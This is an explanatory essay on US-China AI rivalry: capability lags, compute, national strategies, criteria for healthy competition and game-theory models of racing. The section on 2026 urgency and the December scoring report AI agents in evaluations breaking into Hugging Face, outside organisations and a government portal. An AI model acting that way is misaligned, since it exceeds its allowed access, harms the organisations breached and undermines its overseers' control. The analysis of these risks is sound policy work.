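# Healthy competition between the United States and China on AI, and how the two might govern the path to superintelligence

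## The two countries' positions in AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of AI. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are some months behind and give many of their models away. Both governments regard AI as a source of economic and military strength and compete over it. Since 2026 they have also been talking to each other about its dangers.

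Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and customers use it through an app or a paid interface.

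Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general. An ordinary chatbot is SI in that second sense, so readers of American statements on the subject have to check which sense the speaker means.

### How far behind Chinese models are

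The usual measure of the gap between the two countries is the lag, meaning the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score derived from many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests on Chinese models, and reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May (CAISI 2026) and on GLM-5.2 in July (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes a newer estimate for the same skills.

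| Measurement | Models compared | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese against best American, since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (lowest 4, highest 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight against best closed, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the American frontier | Five fields, from mathematics to cyber | About 8 months |
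| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against earlier American models | General, and cyber separately | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and, in cyber, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It did not give the gap in months, so the table shows the time from those releases to GLM-5.2's release in June.

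The estimates differ partly because they compare different groups of models. Epoch's seven-month estimate measures how far Chinese models trail American ones, while its four-month estimate measures how far open models trail closed ones, regardless of country. The four-month estimate therefore counts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss among the trailing models, but not the closed models in Alibaba's Qwen series. People often quote it as China's lag because the strongest open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese. The estimates also cover different periods. Epoch put the gap between open and closed models at about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has since widened slightly.

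The choice of tests matters more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 Pro is roughly level with American models two months older. On CAISI's it is level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model solves the task with probability

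$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits the abilities to the results and gives equal weight to each of the five fields. V4 Pro came out at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, a difference that amounts to more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. Almost none of that difference shows on a public mathematics contest, where both models scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

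An obvious explanation is that developers can tune a model to a public test, or that the questions end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern in other data, with public benchmarks understating the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can make Chinese models look worse than they are, because testers often rent them from third-party hosts, and a poor host can lower a model's scores. CAISI avoided that problem by running V4 Pro on cloud hardware it controlled.

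The newsletter Interconnects AI has criticised CAISI's result because a few unusual tests, including PortBench, weigh heavily on the total. It also objects that CAISI and Epoch both run models in a bare set-up, with a command line and a fixed limit on text, while developers now train them to work inside fuller coding tools. CAISI could reply to the first criticism that it fixed its list of tests before it saw any results. That rules out picking tests to make a Chinese model look bad, but it doesn't show that the list is representative. UK AISI, using its own narrow cyber tasks, also matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, which is some evidence that CAISI's position as a US government agency didn't bias its result for that model.

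The estimated lag also depends on how it is counted, because models come out every few weeks or months and a Chinese model seldom has exactly the score of an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that an analyst can count from the frontier model just below the Chinese one, which makes the lag too long, or from the one just above, which makes it too short, or can fit smooth curves to both countries' scores. For example, Epoch AI gave 151.6 points to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, which puts it between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is eight months counted from GPT-5 and five counted from Gemini 3 Pro. Neither count allows for the large error in Kimi K2.6's score, which has a confidence interval of 148 to 159, wide enough to include GPT-5.5's score.

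Headlines about the gap between American and Chinese AI can conflict within weeks of each other. In October 2026, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure compares scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4, and it does not correspond to a fixed number of months. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to nine months, with American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) among the causes. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked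 third in the world when it was released in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

For general ability, a lag of four to eight months is a reasonable planning assumption in mid-2026, though any single number is suspect. Cyber skills need separate treatment because American models improved abruptly in April 2026, and UK AISI cautioned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump. So far they seem not to have. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI updated in August, gives no lag in months but shows clear gaps in performance. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.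 On 41 tasks involving known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did on about 20. Epoch's October estimate of a six to seven month lag is consistent with these results, because six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release in August is early 2026, before the jump.

### Chips, money, electricity and people

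Chinese developers trail mainly because they are short of compute. Chan (2026) attributes the shortage to American export controls on advanced chips and a lack of capital in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a US House committee. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors, plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. When Chan testified in April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest $650 billion that year, an average of more than $160 billion each.

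China is replacing foreign AI chips in its home market faster than it is matching their performance. Chinese companies had nearly 41% of that market in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026. Each is well below Nvidia's best in speed and memory, so Huawei wires hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity. Manufacturing is the tighter limit. Export controls keep Chinese chipmakers from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they expose each wafer several times with older equipment, which ruins more chips and makes the good ones more expensive. They aim to raise output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years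 away.

The United States has a harder problem with electricity than China does. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years it has built as much capacity as the entire American grid. American data centres are waiting for permits, grid connections and transformers, and the International Energy Agency expects their consumption to more than double between 2024 and 2030, to about 9% of national demand. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian disputes some observers' conclusion that China will win on power alone. She points out that industry takes almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that cheap power helps developers run inefficient chips but cannot replace chips they don't have. Her argument is persuasive as long as chips remain scarcer than power in China, which depends on how well the chip factories do.

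AI researchers are hard to divide between the two countries because many Chinese researchers work in the United States. Chan writes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-born researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. People of Chinese origin were 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have less compute for experiments, so researchers still move mostly from China to the United States.

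### Open models and use in industry

China is strongest in getting its models used. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, along with detailed technical reports. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, total downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones, and Alibaba's Qwen has displaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family. American companies have also built on Chinese models; Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia have released open-weight models too, but most leading US developers earn their money by selling access to closed models, so they have little reason to give their best ones away.

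Low prices are a large part of Chinese models' appeal. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro didn't get as far. Low prices also hurt the sellers. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese AI industry could stay unprofitable until 2030, in a home market with more than 1,100 language models.

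China has the advantage of scale in factories and machines. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, a summary of Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, puts China ahead in robot installations, patents and publications, and the United States ahead in notable models, private capital and the influence of its patents. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Tesla and Google's Waymo still lead in self-driving cars, and American laboratories have some of the best software for robots, but they lack a supply chain like China's for building robots in quantity. These counts don't measure how much AI has raised output in either economy, and downloads and robot installations are rather indirect signs of adoption.

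### What each government is trying to do

The White House published the American strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. Its first part covers speeding up innovation, mainly through lighter regulation but also through support for open-weight models. The second covers building data centres, chip factories and power supply. The third covers exporting American AI to allies and tightening controls on what reaches rivals. Later policy has kept the emphasis on private companies. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police", and the promise is not legally binding.

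China's central document is the "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in August 2025 to promote AI adoption. The government wants AI used in research, manufacturing, consumer goods, public services and administration, with AI devices and agents in more than 70% of their intended settings by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, the leadership also addresses supply. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, above all in semiconductors, and makes robotics a priority, with support from a $138 billion national venture fund.

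Chan infers that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a general-purpose technology for the whole economy rather than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area. It is therefore disputed whether the two countries are in the same race. His reading fits the documents, but it has limits as a forecast. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of building general intelligence, China's military and security agencies have their own uses for AI, and a government that needs better models for its factories will end up with better models for other purposes.

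### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In April 2026 two American closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. CAISI reported that on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June, scored 21%.

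Over the summer, the danger moved beyond test scores to real attacks, which nobody at the companies running the models had ordered. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its August report that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

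American developers made these mistakes with American models, but they also matter to China. An open-weight Chinese model may match a closed American model's capabilities some months later, and its developer can then neither withdraw it nor monitor how people use it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it. Epoch AI reported that by the end of October, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 per browser release. Criminals can use such a model against Chinese banks and hospitals as easily as against American ones.

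American policymakers often argue that a larger lead would give the United States room to be cautious. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer. The lag between the two countries is a matter of months, and each is exposed to AI systems that the other's developers release or lose control of. The practical question for both governments is what kind of relationship to aim for.

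## What would count as healthy competition

Officials in Washington and Beijing both say they want a constructive relationship, but neither government would accept the other's description of one. A fair test of an arrangement therefore has to leave open which country comes out ahead, and it has to suit a contest with no agreed end. In the podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, says that both American parties want to compete with China but that nobody agrees on the end state. He calls competition "more verb than outcome", so a healthy rivalry is a condition that can last for years, and outsiders should be able to see whether it still holds.

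### Seven criteria

| Criterion | Definition | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of war | Neither government expects to gain from force, and a clash can stop before it spreads | Leaders and commanders answer each other's calls during an incident | Either side plants malware in the other's power or water systems, or threatens its data centres |
| Low risk of losing control of AI | People can correct or stop the AI systems they run | Developers catch misbehaving systems themselves, and serious incidents become rarer as models improve | Victims notice an attack before the developer does, or developers cut testing to keep pace with the other country |
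| No strong reward for a secret dash or a first strike | A government that secretly sped ahead, or sabotaged its rival's AI projects, would gain little that lasted | Each side would notice a dash in time to respond | Officials plan on a decisive lead, or on striking before the rival gets one |
| Useful products and research | Developers compete by making things that people want | Better and cheaper tools reach ordinary users in both countries | Restrictions cut off civilian users, or most new effort goes into weapons |
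| No unchecked concentration of power | Someone independent can stop whoever controls the strongest AI | A court, legislature or auditor overrules a developer or an agency, which complies | One state, company or group controls the strongest systems and no outsider can inspect them |
| Compliance that needs little trust | Each side can check the other's promises, or both would keep them out of self-interest | Independent evidence settles an accusation of cheating | Each side has only the other's word |
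| Survival through a crisis or a change of leader | Officials keep using the arrangement when relations worsen or a new leader takes office | AI talks continue through a dispute over Taiwan or trade | Meetings lapse after an election |

The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan regardless of how AI develops. AI adds to the danger because armed forces that rely on it have less time to decide, a worry that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, raises in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026).

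AI accidents alone are a poor measure of the relationship between the United States and China, because American companies also compete with each other and would make mistakes without a foreign rival. Better evidence of unhealthy competition is a decision to test less, or to refuse a safety rule, on the grounds that the other country might catch up.

How much a government gains from a secret dash depends on how quickly its rival can detect it and respond. Suppose the government needs twelve months to turn a secret project into a decisive advantage, and its rival notices after nine. The rival then has a response window of three months. If it can catch up or protect itself in that time, the dash gains little. If it needs six months, the dash is worthwhile, and a rival that expects to be too late has a reason to sabotage the project early. Quicker detection and defences make both the dash and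 the sabotage less attractive.

For products and research, the effect on ordinary users matters more than governments' stated intentions. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, the host, Nathan Labenz, told Sullivan that the case for American export controls had widened. Supporters had first wanted to keep chips out of advanced weapons, but some now mainly hoped that the United States could run ten times as many AI agents as China. Labenz said people in China might well ask whether America was trying to deny them an AI doctor. Sullivan answered that this was not the aim and, he believed, would not be the result. He added that Chinese technology companies have such close ties to the military that Washington cannot sell them chips for civilian use alone. He may be right, but the controls would still be unhealthy by this standard if Chinese hospitals had to go without AI.

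Having two rival superpowers gives some protection against one of them dominating the world, but not against a company or a small group of officials gaining too much power at home. Sullivan lists the concentration of wealth and power among AI's economic risks.

Some promises require more trust than others. A government whose banks are under attack from a runaway AI agent gains by warning others, so it will probably keep a promise to warn them. A promise to stop training models beyond a certain size is harder to rely on, because a government could gain by breaking it and, as Sullivan points out, algorithms are much harder to count than missiles.

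### Where the criteria conflict

Inspection can alarm a country as well as reassure it. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department set terms for selling certain advanced chips to China, including that the chips pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the testing requirement heightened Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors (hidden ways into the hardware). By late May, Nvidia had not delivered any of the H200 chips that Washington had approved for about ten Chinese companies, though China's wish to build up its own chip industry was also a reason. Talks about AI models run into a similar problem, because a developer that explains how it caught a model breaking into a server also tells its rival what the model can do and which defences failed.

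Some people think parity would be stabilising. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might help, since the only atomic bombs ever used in war were dropped while the United States had a monopoly. But one war is weak evidence for a general rule, and a leader with a rival close behind has more reason to skip tests. Parity would also alarm Washington. Kahl regards China as the only country able to displace the United States as the world's most influential power, and anyone who shares that view will see parity as a step towards defeat. A large American lead would ease those fears, but it would also increase China's.

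It is also hard to spread AI widely while keeping it under control. Open-weight models keep any one company from owning the technology, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. If only a few closely supervised companies may build frontier models, accidents are easier to stop, but those companies and their supervisors become very powerful.

A durable agreement, such as a detailed treaty, could also bind the next president to the wrong limits. Sullivan thinks it is too early to fix a framework because experts disagree on whether superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, is a few years away or AI is an ordinary technology that will take decades to adopt. Two leaders can easily revise an informal understanding, but a successor can also drop it easily.

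There is no formula for resolving these conflicts, but the criteria shouldn't be weighted equally. The world might never recover from a nuclear war or an AI system that nobody can stop, so an arrangement should have to keep both risks low before its other benefits count. Adding the seven scores together would be a mistake, because cheap software could then make up for a greater chance of war.

### Washington's version

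The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit in Beijing says the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The Trump administration's first concern on AI is to stay ahead. Its AI Action Plan says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" (quoted by the consultancy American Global Strategies, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on AI talks with China, said in May that the United States could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead". According to Fudan University, he also wanted to put American practices and values into AI models and then spread them worldwide.

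Guardrails have a small place in this. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent proposed exchanging methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump spoke against regulation to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, but reports differ on his wording. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "any form of robust regulation". Only the first version would leave room for strong American rules. Both quote him as saying that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. On the same day, he and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum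 guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump's public statements are an unreliable guide to the diplomacy. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that officials were already discussing guardrails in September while he rejected them in public.

Bessent also believes that China wants to talk because the United States is ahead. That is plausible but hard to test, since Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear criminals and runaway AI agents. If talks do depend on an American lead, every success by a Chinese laboratory damages the relationship, and Beijing has to accept second place for as long as the arrangement lasts.

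### Beijing's version

Xi's phrase for the relationship is almost the same as the White House's, but he defines it at greater length. *A new vision of China-U.S. relations* (Teng, 2026) lists the definition's four parts, citing the Foreign Ministry: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences, and a peace that both can expect to last. Chinese officials call the second part "healthy stability", although the Chinese government's website also translates it as "sound stability with moderate competition". Foreign Minister Wang Yi says that the rivals should learn from each other and compete fairly under rules, and that the purpose of competing is "to outdo oneself" (*The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, in the newsletter Tracking People's Daily). Diao Daming of Renmin University told China Daily that healthy competition lets both sides develop and is no "life-or-death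 struggle".

A commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, is more pointed. It compares good competition to a track meet and bad competition to a boxing match, and it condemns anyone who seeks an advantage by tying the hands and feet of others. Beijing sees American export controls this way, as a breach of a good relationship, while Washington uses them to keep its lead and considers them compatible with one. American officials also accuse China of competing unfairly. Sullivan complains of Chinese subsidies that flood foreign markets with cheap goods and of Chinese malware in American infrastructure.

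Asia Society's *China 5* notes that Beijing's concept of strategic stability goes beyond that of the Cold War, when each side held back for fear of destruction. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit. It finds that China's account makes stability conditional on respect for its "core interests", above all Taiwan, while the White House fact sheet omits Taiwan. In Liu's reading, Washington wants economic calm and Beijing wants political caution. Beijing is also thinking about its relative position. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan, wrote after the summit that the arrangement "wins time and space for our development".

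Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. In the summer he had called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Foreign Ministry also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI and describes the dialogue with Washington as one pathway to that, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump objects to "globalist" rules, so the UN role is unlikely for now. Agreement on human control is more promising because Bessent uses nearly the same words, though neither government has explained how an outsider would tell whether a given system is under control.

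The two countries also differ over what AI talks are for. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in an earlier round, China treated the talks as a central part of improving overall relations, much like the old climate talks, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. If Beijing still thinks this way, a dispute over Taiwan could easily stop the AI talks too.

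### Sullivan's managed competition

Sullivan wants the United States to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough that it never becomes a war. He told Labenz that he expects no end state in which one country wins. He rejects regime change in China as a goal, and he doubts that a grand bargain could work because he considers competition a lasting feature of the relationship. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he calls technology the central front of the rivalry. Coordination has been slow. Almost nobody disputes that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, yet it took more than a year of negotiation before Biden and Xi declared this in November 2024.

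Labenz objected that if each country suspects the other of seeking strategic dominance, they are in an arms race in which neither can see what the other is building. Sullivan replied that at this stage some ambiguity is better than a declaration either way. That is sensible while nobody knows what AI will be able to do, but it gives a nervous rival a reason to speed ahead in secret. One of Sullivan's aims is to keep any other country from getting so far ahead that the United States could do nothing about it. China could adopt the same aim, and then neither country could tolerate a sufficiently large lead by the other.

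### Three models of rivalry

Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, is mainly concerned with whose values AI will spread around the world. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that American leaders assume one of three models of the competition without examining it.

Under breakaway dominance, the country that masters AI first gains so much power that its values spread by themselves, as British law and language spread after the industrial revolution. Drexel thinks this is unlikely because China follows within months and a lasting lead would need a breakthrough the leader could defend. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. A failed attempt at dominance may also do harm. At roundtables in 2024, nuclear disarmament experts warned that treating AI as a security contest could block cooperation,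 according to Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on A.I. Competition with China*.

In the encoded-values model, the United States and China compete over the values developers build into their AI systems and how widely they sell those systems. China requires AI to "uphold core socialist values", and Drexel sees no American programme of similar ambition. His own main example, the internet, shows how uncertain this method is. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned its part into a tool for censorship and surveillance.

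His third model is diplomacy, in which rivals gradually build shared controls. He concedes that many of its advocates are naive but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear controls because it suited both. Diplomacy also benefited the United States in other ways. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 helped lead to the International Atomic Energy Agency and drew the Soviet Union into an expensive contest to build reactors abroad. Later limits on the number of weapons let the United States pursue better ones at lower cost.

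Drexel wants Washington to spread its effort across all three and stop fixating on the first. To him, a good outcome is one where American values prevail, and diplomacy is partly a way to beat China. That makes it easier to win support for agreements in Washington but harder in Beijing, where, Sullivan says, officials are already suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk. Drexel also says little about loss of control in the essay, which he published in June, before the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

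### Scoring December 2026

The evidence for early December supports nothing finer than good, mixed, poor or unknown.

| Criterion | Score | Main evidence | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Mixed | No fighting and three summits since May, with Taiwan unsettled | Weak, mostly leaders' statements |
| Loss of control | Poor | Break-ins by the agents of several American developers | Strong on the incidents, weaker on whether rivalry caused them |
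| Secret dash or first strike | Unknown | No public sign of either | Very weak, since both would be secret |
| Useful products and research | Good | Strong closed models, cheap open ones, and companies that build on both | Strong on prices and downloads, weak on economic effects |
| Concentration of power | Mixed | Several capable developers in each country, under few binding outside checks | Moderate |
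| Need for trust | Poor | A warning channel and exchanges of testing methods, without inspection | Moderate, from official descriptions |
| Survival | Mixed | AI talks lapsed in 2025, and the November summit went ahead despite a new chip rule | Moderate, from one failure and one short test |

According to one sentence in a Chinese account of their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, which helps reduce the risk of war. But Sullivan and Kahl both describe Chinese malware inside American infrastructure, and Kahl thinks it is probably meant to cut off power if war comes. Neither government has given the public a reason to think the malware is gone.

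In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His statement is direct evidence of rivalry weakening a precaution, and it makes it harder to blame the companies alone for the poor score on loss of control. However, it doesn't show that any rule he turned down would have stopped the OpenAI agents that hacked into an Australian government portal and other sites.

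Power is divided fairly well between companies but less well between countries. In late 2025, Kahl estimated that about 75% of the world's high-end AI compute was in the United States or controlled by American cloud companies, and about 15% was in China. Checks on power are weak inside each country. The White House accord of September is only voluntary, and Sullivan sees power in China concentrating further around Xi.

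AI talks between the United States and China have already lapsed once. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but nobody scheduled the second round after Trump took office in 2025. A tariff war followed, then a truce in October 2025 that a commentary from Fudan University calls "short and fragile". On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. Beijing objected, but the presidents still met three days later. Wu Xinbo told Global Times that the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections hadn't changed Trump's approach to China. But midterms don't replace the president, so the 2025 lapse is still the only evidence of what happens to AI talks when a new president takes office.

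American and Chinese officials would judge the same events differently. An American official would see the November chip rule as protecting the lead that makes talks possible, while a Chinese official would see it as unfairly holding China back. An early test is due in January, when the trade truce expires, although BigGo Finance reports that both leaders agreed to maintain it. The need for trust will be easier to judge after the first serious AI incident, when each government will learn whether the other warns it before the press reports the incident.

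## Whether racing serves either side

The usual argument against slowing AI development is that the other country would not slow down too. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) opens with a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". A Chinese official could say the same about the United States. If each country speeds up only because it expects the other to, both may end up worse off than if neither had.

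### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by testifying against the other, whatever the other does, so both testify and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. If AI competition works the same way, racing is each country's best choice whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

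In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the other to stay does best by staying too, but one who expects the other to leave does better by catching a rabbit. In the AI version of the game, each country does best by holding back if its rival also holds back, and by racing if its rival races.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would gain by breaking its promise, so an agreement needs a punishment for breaking it. In a stag hunt, neither country wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so each needs assurance, meaning good evidence that the other is keeping it.

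An invented example shows what decides between the two games. Restraint here means developing AI no faster than testing allows, and racing means going faster. Suppose that shared success is worth 50 to each country, winning alone 80, losing 20, and a catastrophe 0. If both hold back there is still a 5% risk of catastrophe, so mutual restraint is worth 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 to each. A country that races alone wins unless the race ends in catastrophe, which has probability $r$. It gains by racing only if

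$$80(1-r) > 47.5,$$

which means a risk below about 41%. The table gives the values at a risk on either side of that threshold.

| | Race with a 30% risk | Race with a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 47.5 each | 47.5 each |
| One races alone | 56 for the racer, 14 for the other | 40 for the racer, 10 for the other |
| Both race | 35 each | 25 each |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

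When both race at a 30% risk, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.7 × 50 = 35. That is 12.5 less than under mutual restraint, yet neither country can escape by itself, because it would get only 14 if it held back alone. At a 50% risk, a lone racer gets 40 and would have done better to keep the agreement. Even then, a country has to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival before restraint is the better bet, since holding back against a racer brings only 10. (If racing carried less than a 5% risk, there would be no dilemma at all, and both would rather race.)

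The 41% threshold depends on values that governments would dispute. Setting catastrophe at 0 and losing at 20 treats losing as not much better than catastrophe. If catastrophe is set at −400 instead, because it might end humanity, the threshold falls to about 11%. If catastrophe stays at 0 but winning alone is worth 100, the threshold rises to 52.5%.

The example also leaves out spying, sabotage, war and the chance that a lone racer fails to win. It has each government choose once, whereas companies set much of the pace and can change it from month to month. Perhaps most seriously, it leaves out disagreement about the risk. If Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing puts it at 50%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, will race as well.

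### What formal models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, in which each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of finishing first, which pushes its rivals to cut theirs. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At full enmity ($e=1$), losing is therefore as bad as a disaster.

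The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has applied the idea to countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) a payoff $A$ and the second a smaller payoff $B$. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the slower one still comes first with probability $x$, which is less than one half. Any acceleration imposes a cost $c$ on both. A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its chance of coming first from $\tfrac12$ to $1-x$, and it gains overall when

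$$(\tfrac12 - x)(A-B) > c.$$

The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If $c$ is larger, the game is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a large advantage for whoever comes second would change the result. China could plausibly have such an advantage, since its companies already follow American ones within months at much lower cost.

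Their model has a repeated version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. So two countries tempted to race will find restraint hardest when they think AGI is close, unless they have also come to fear it more. But repetition may not help. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) starts from a single-round game that ends in mutual sabotage and finds that repeated play sharpens the competition. Cooperation becomes possible in his model once he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI systems with the wrong goals.

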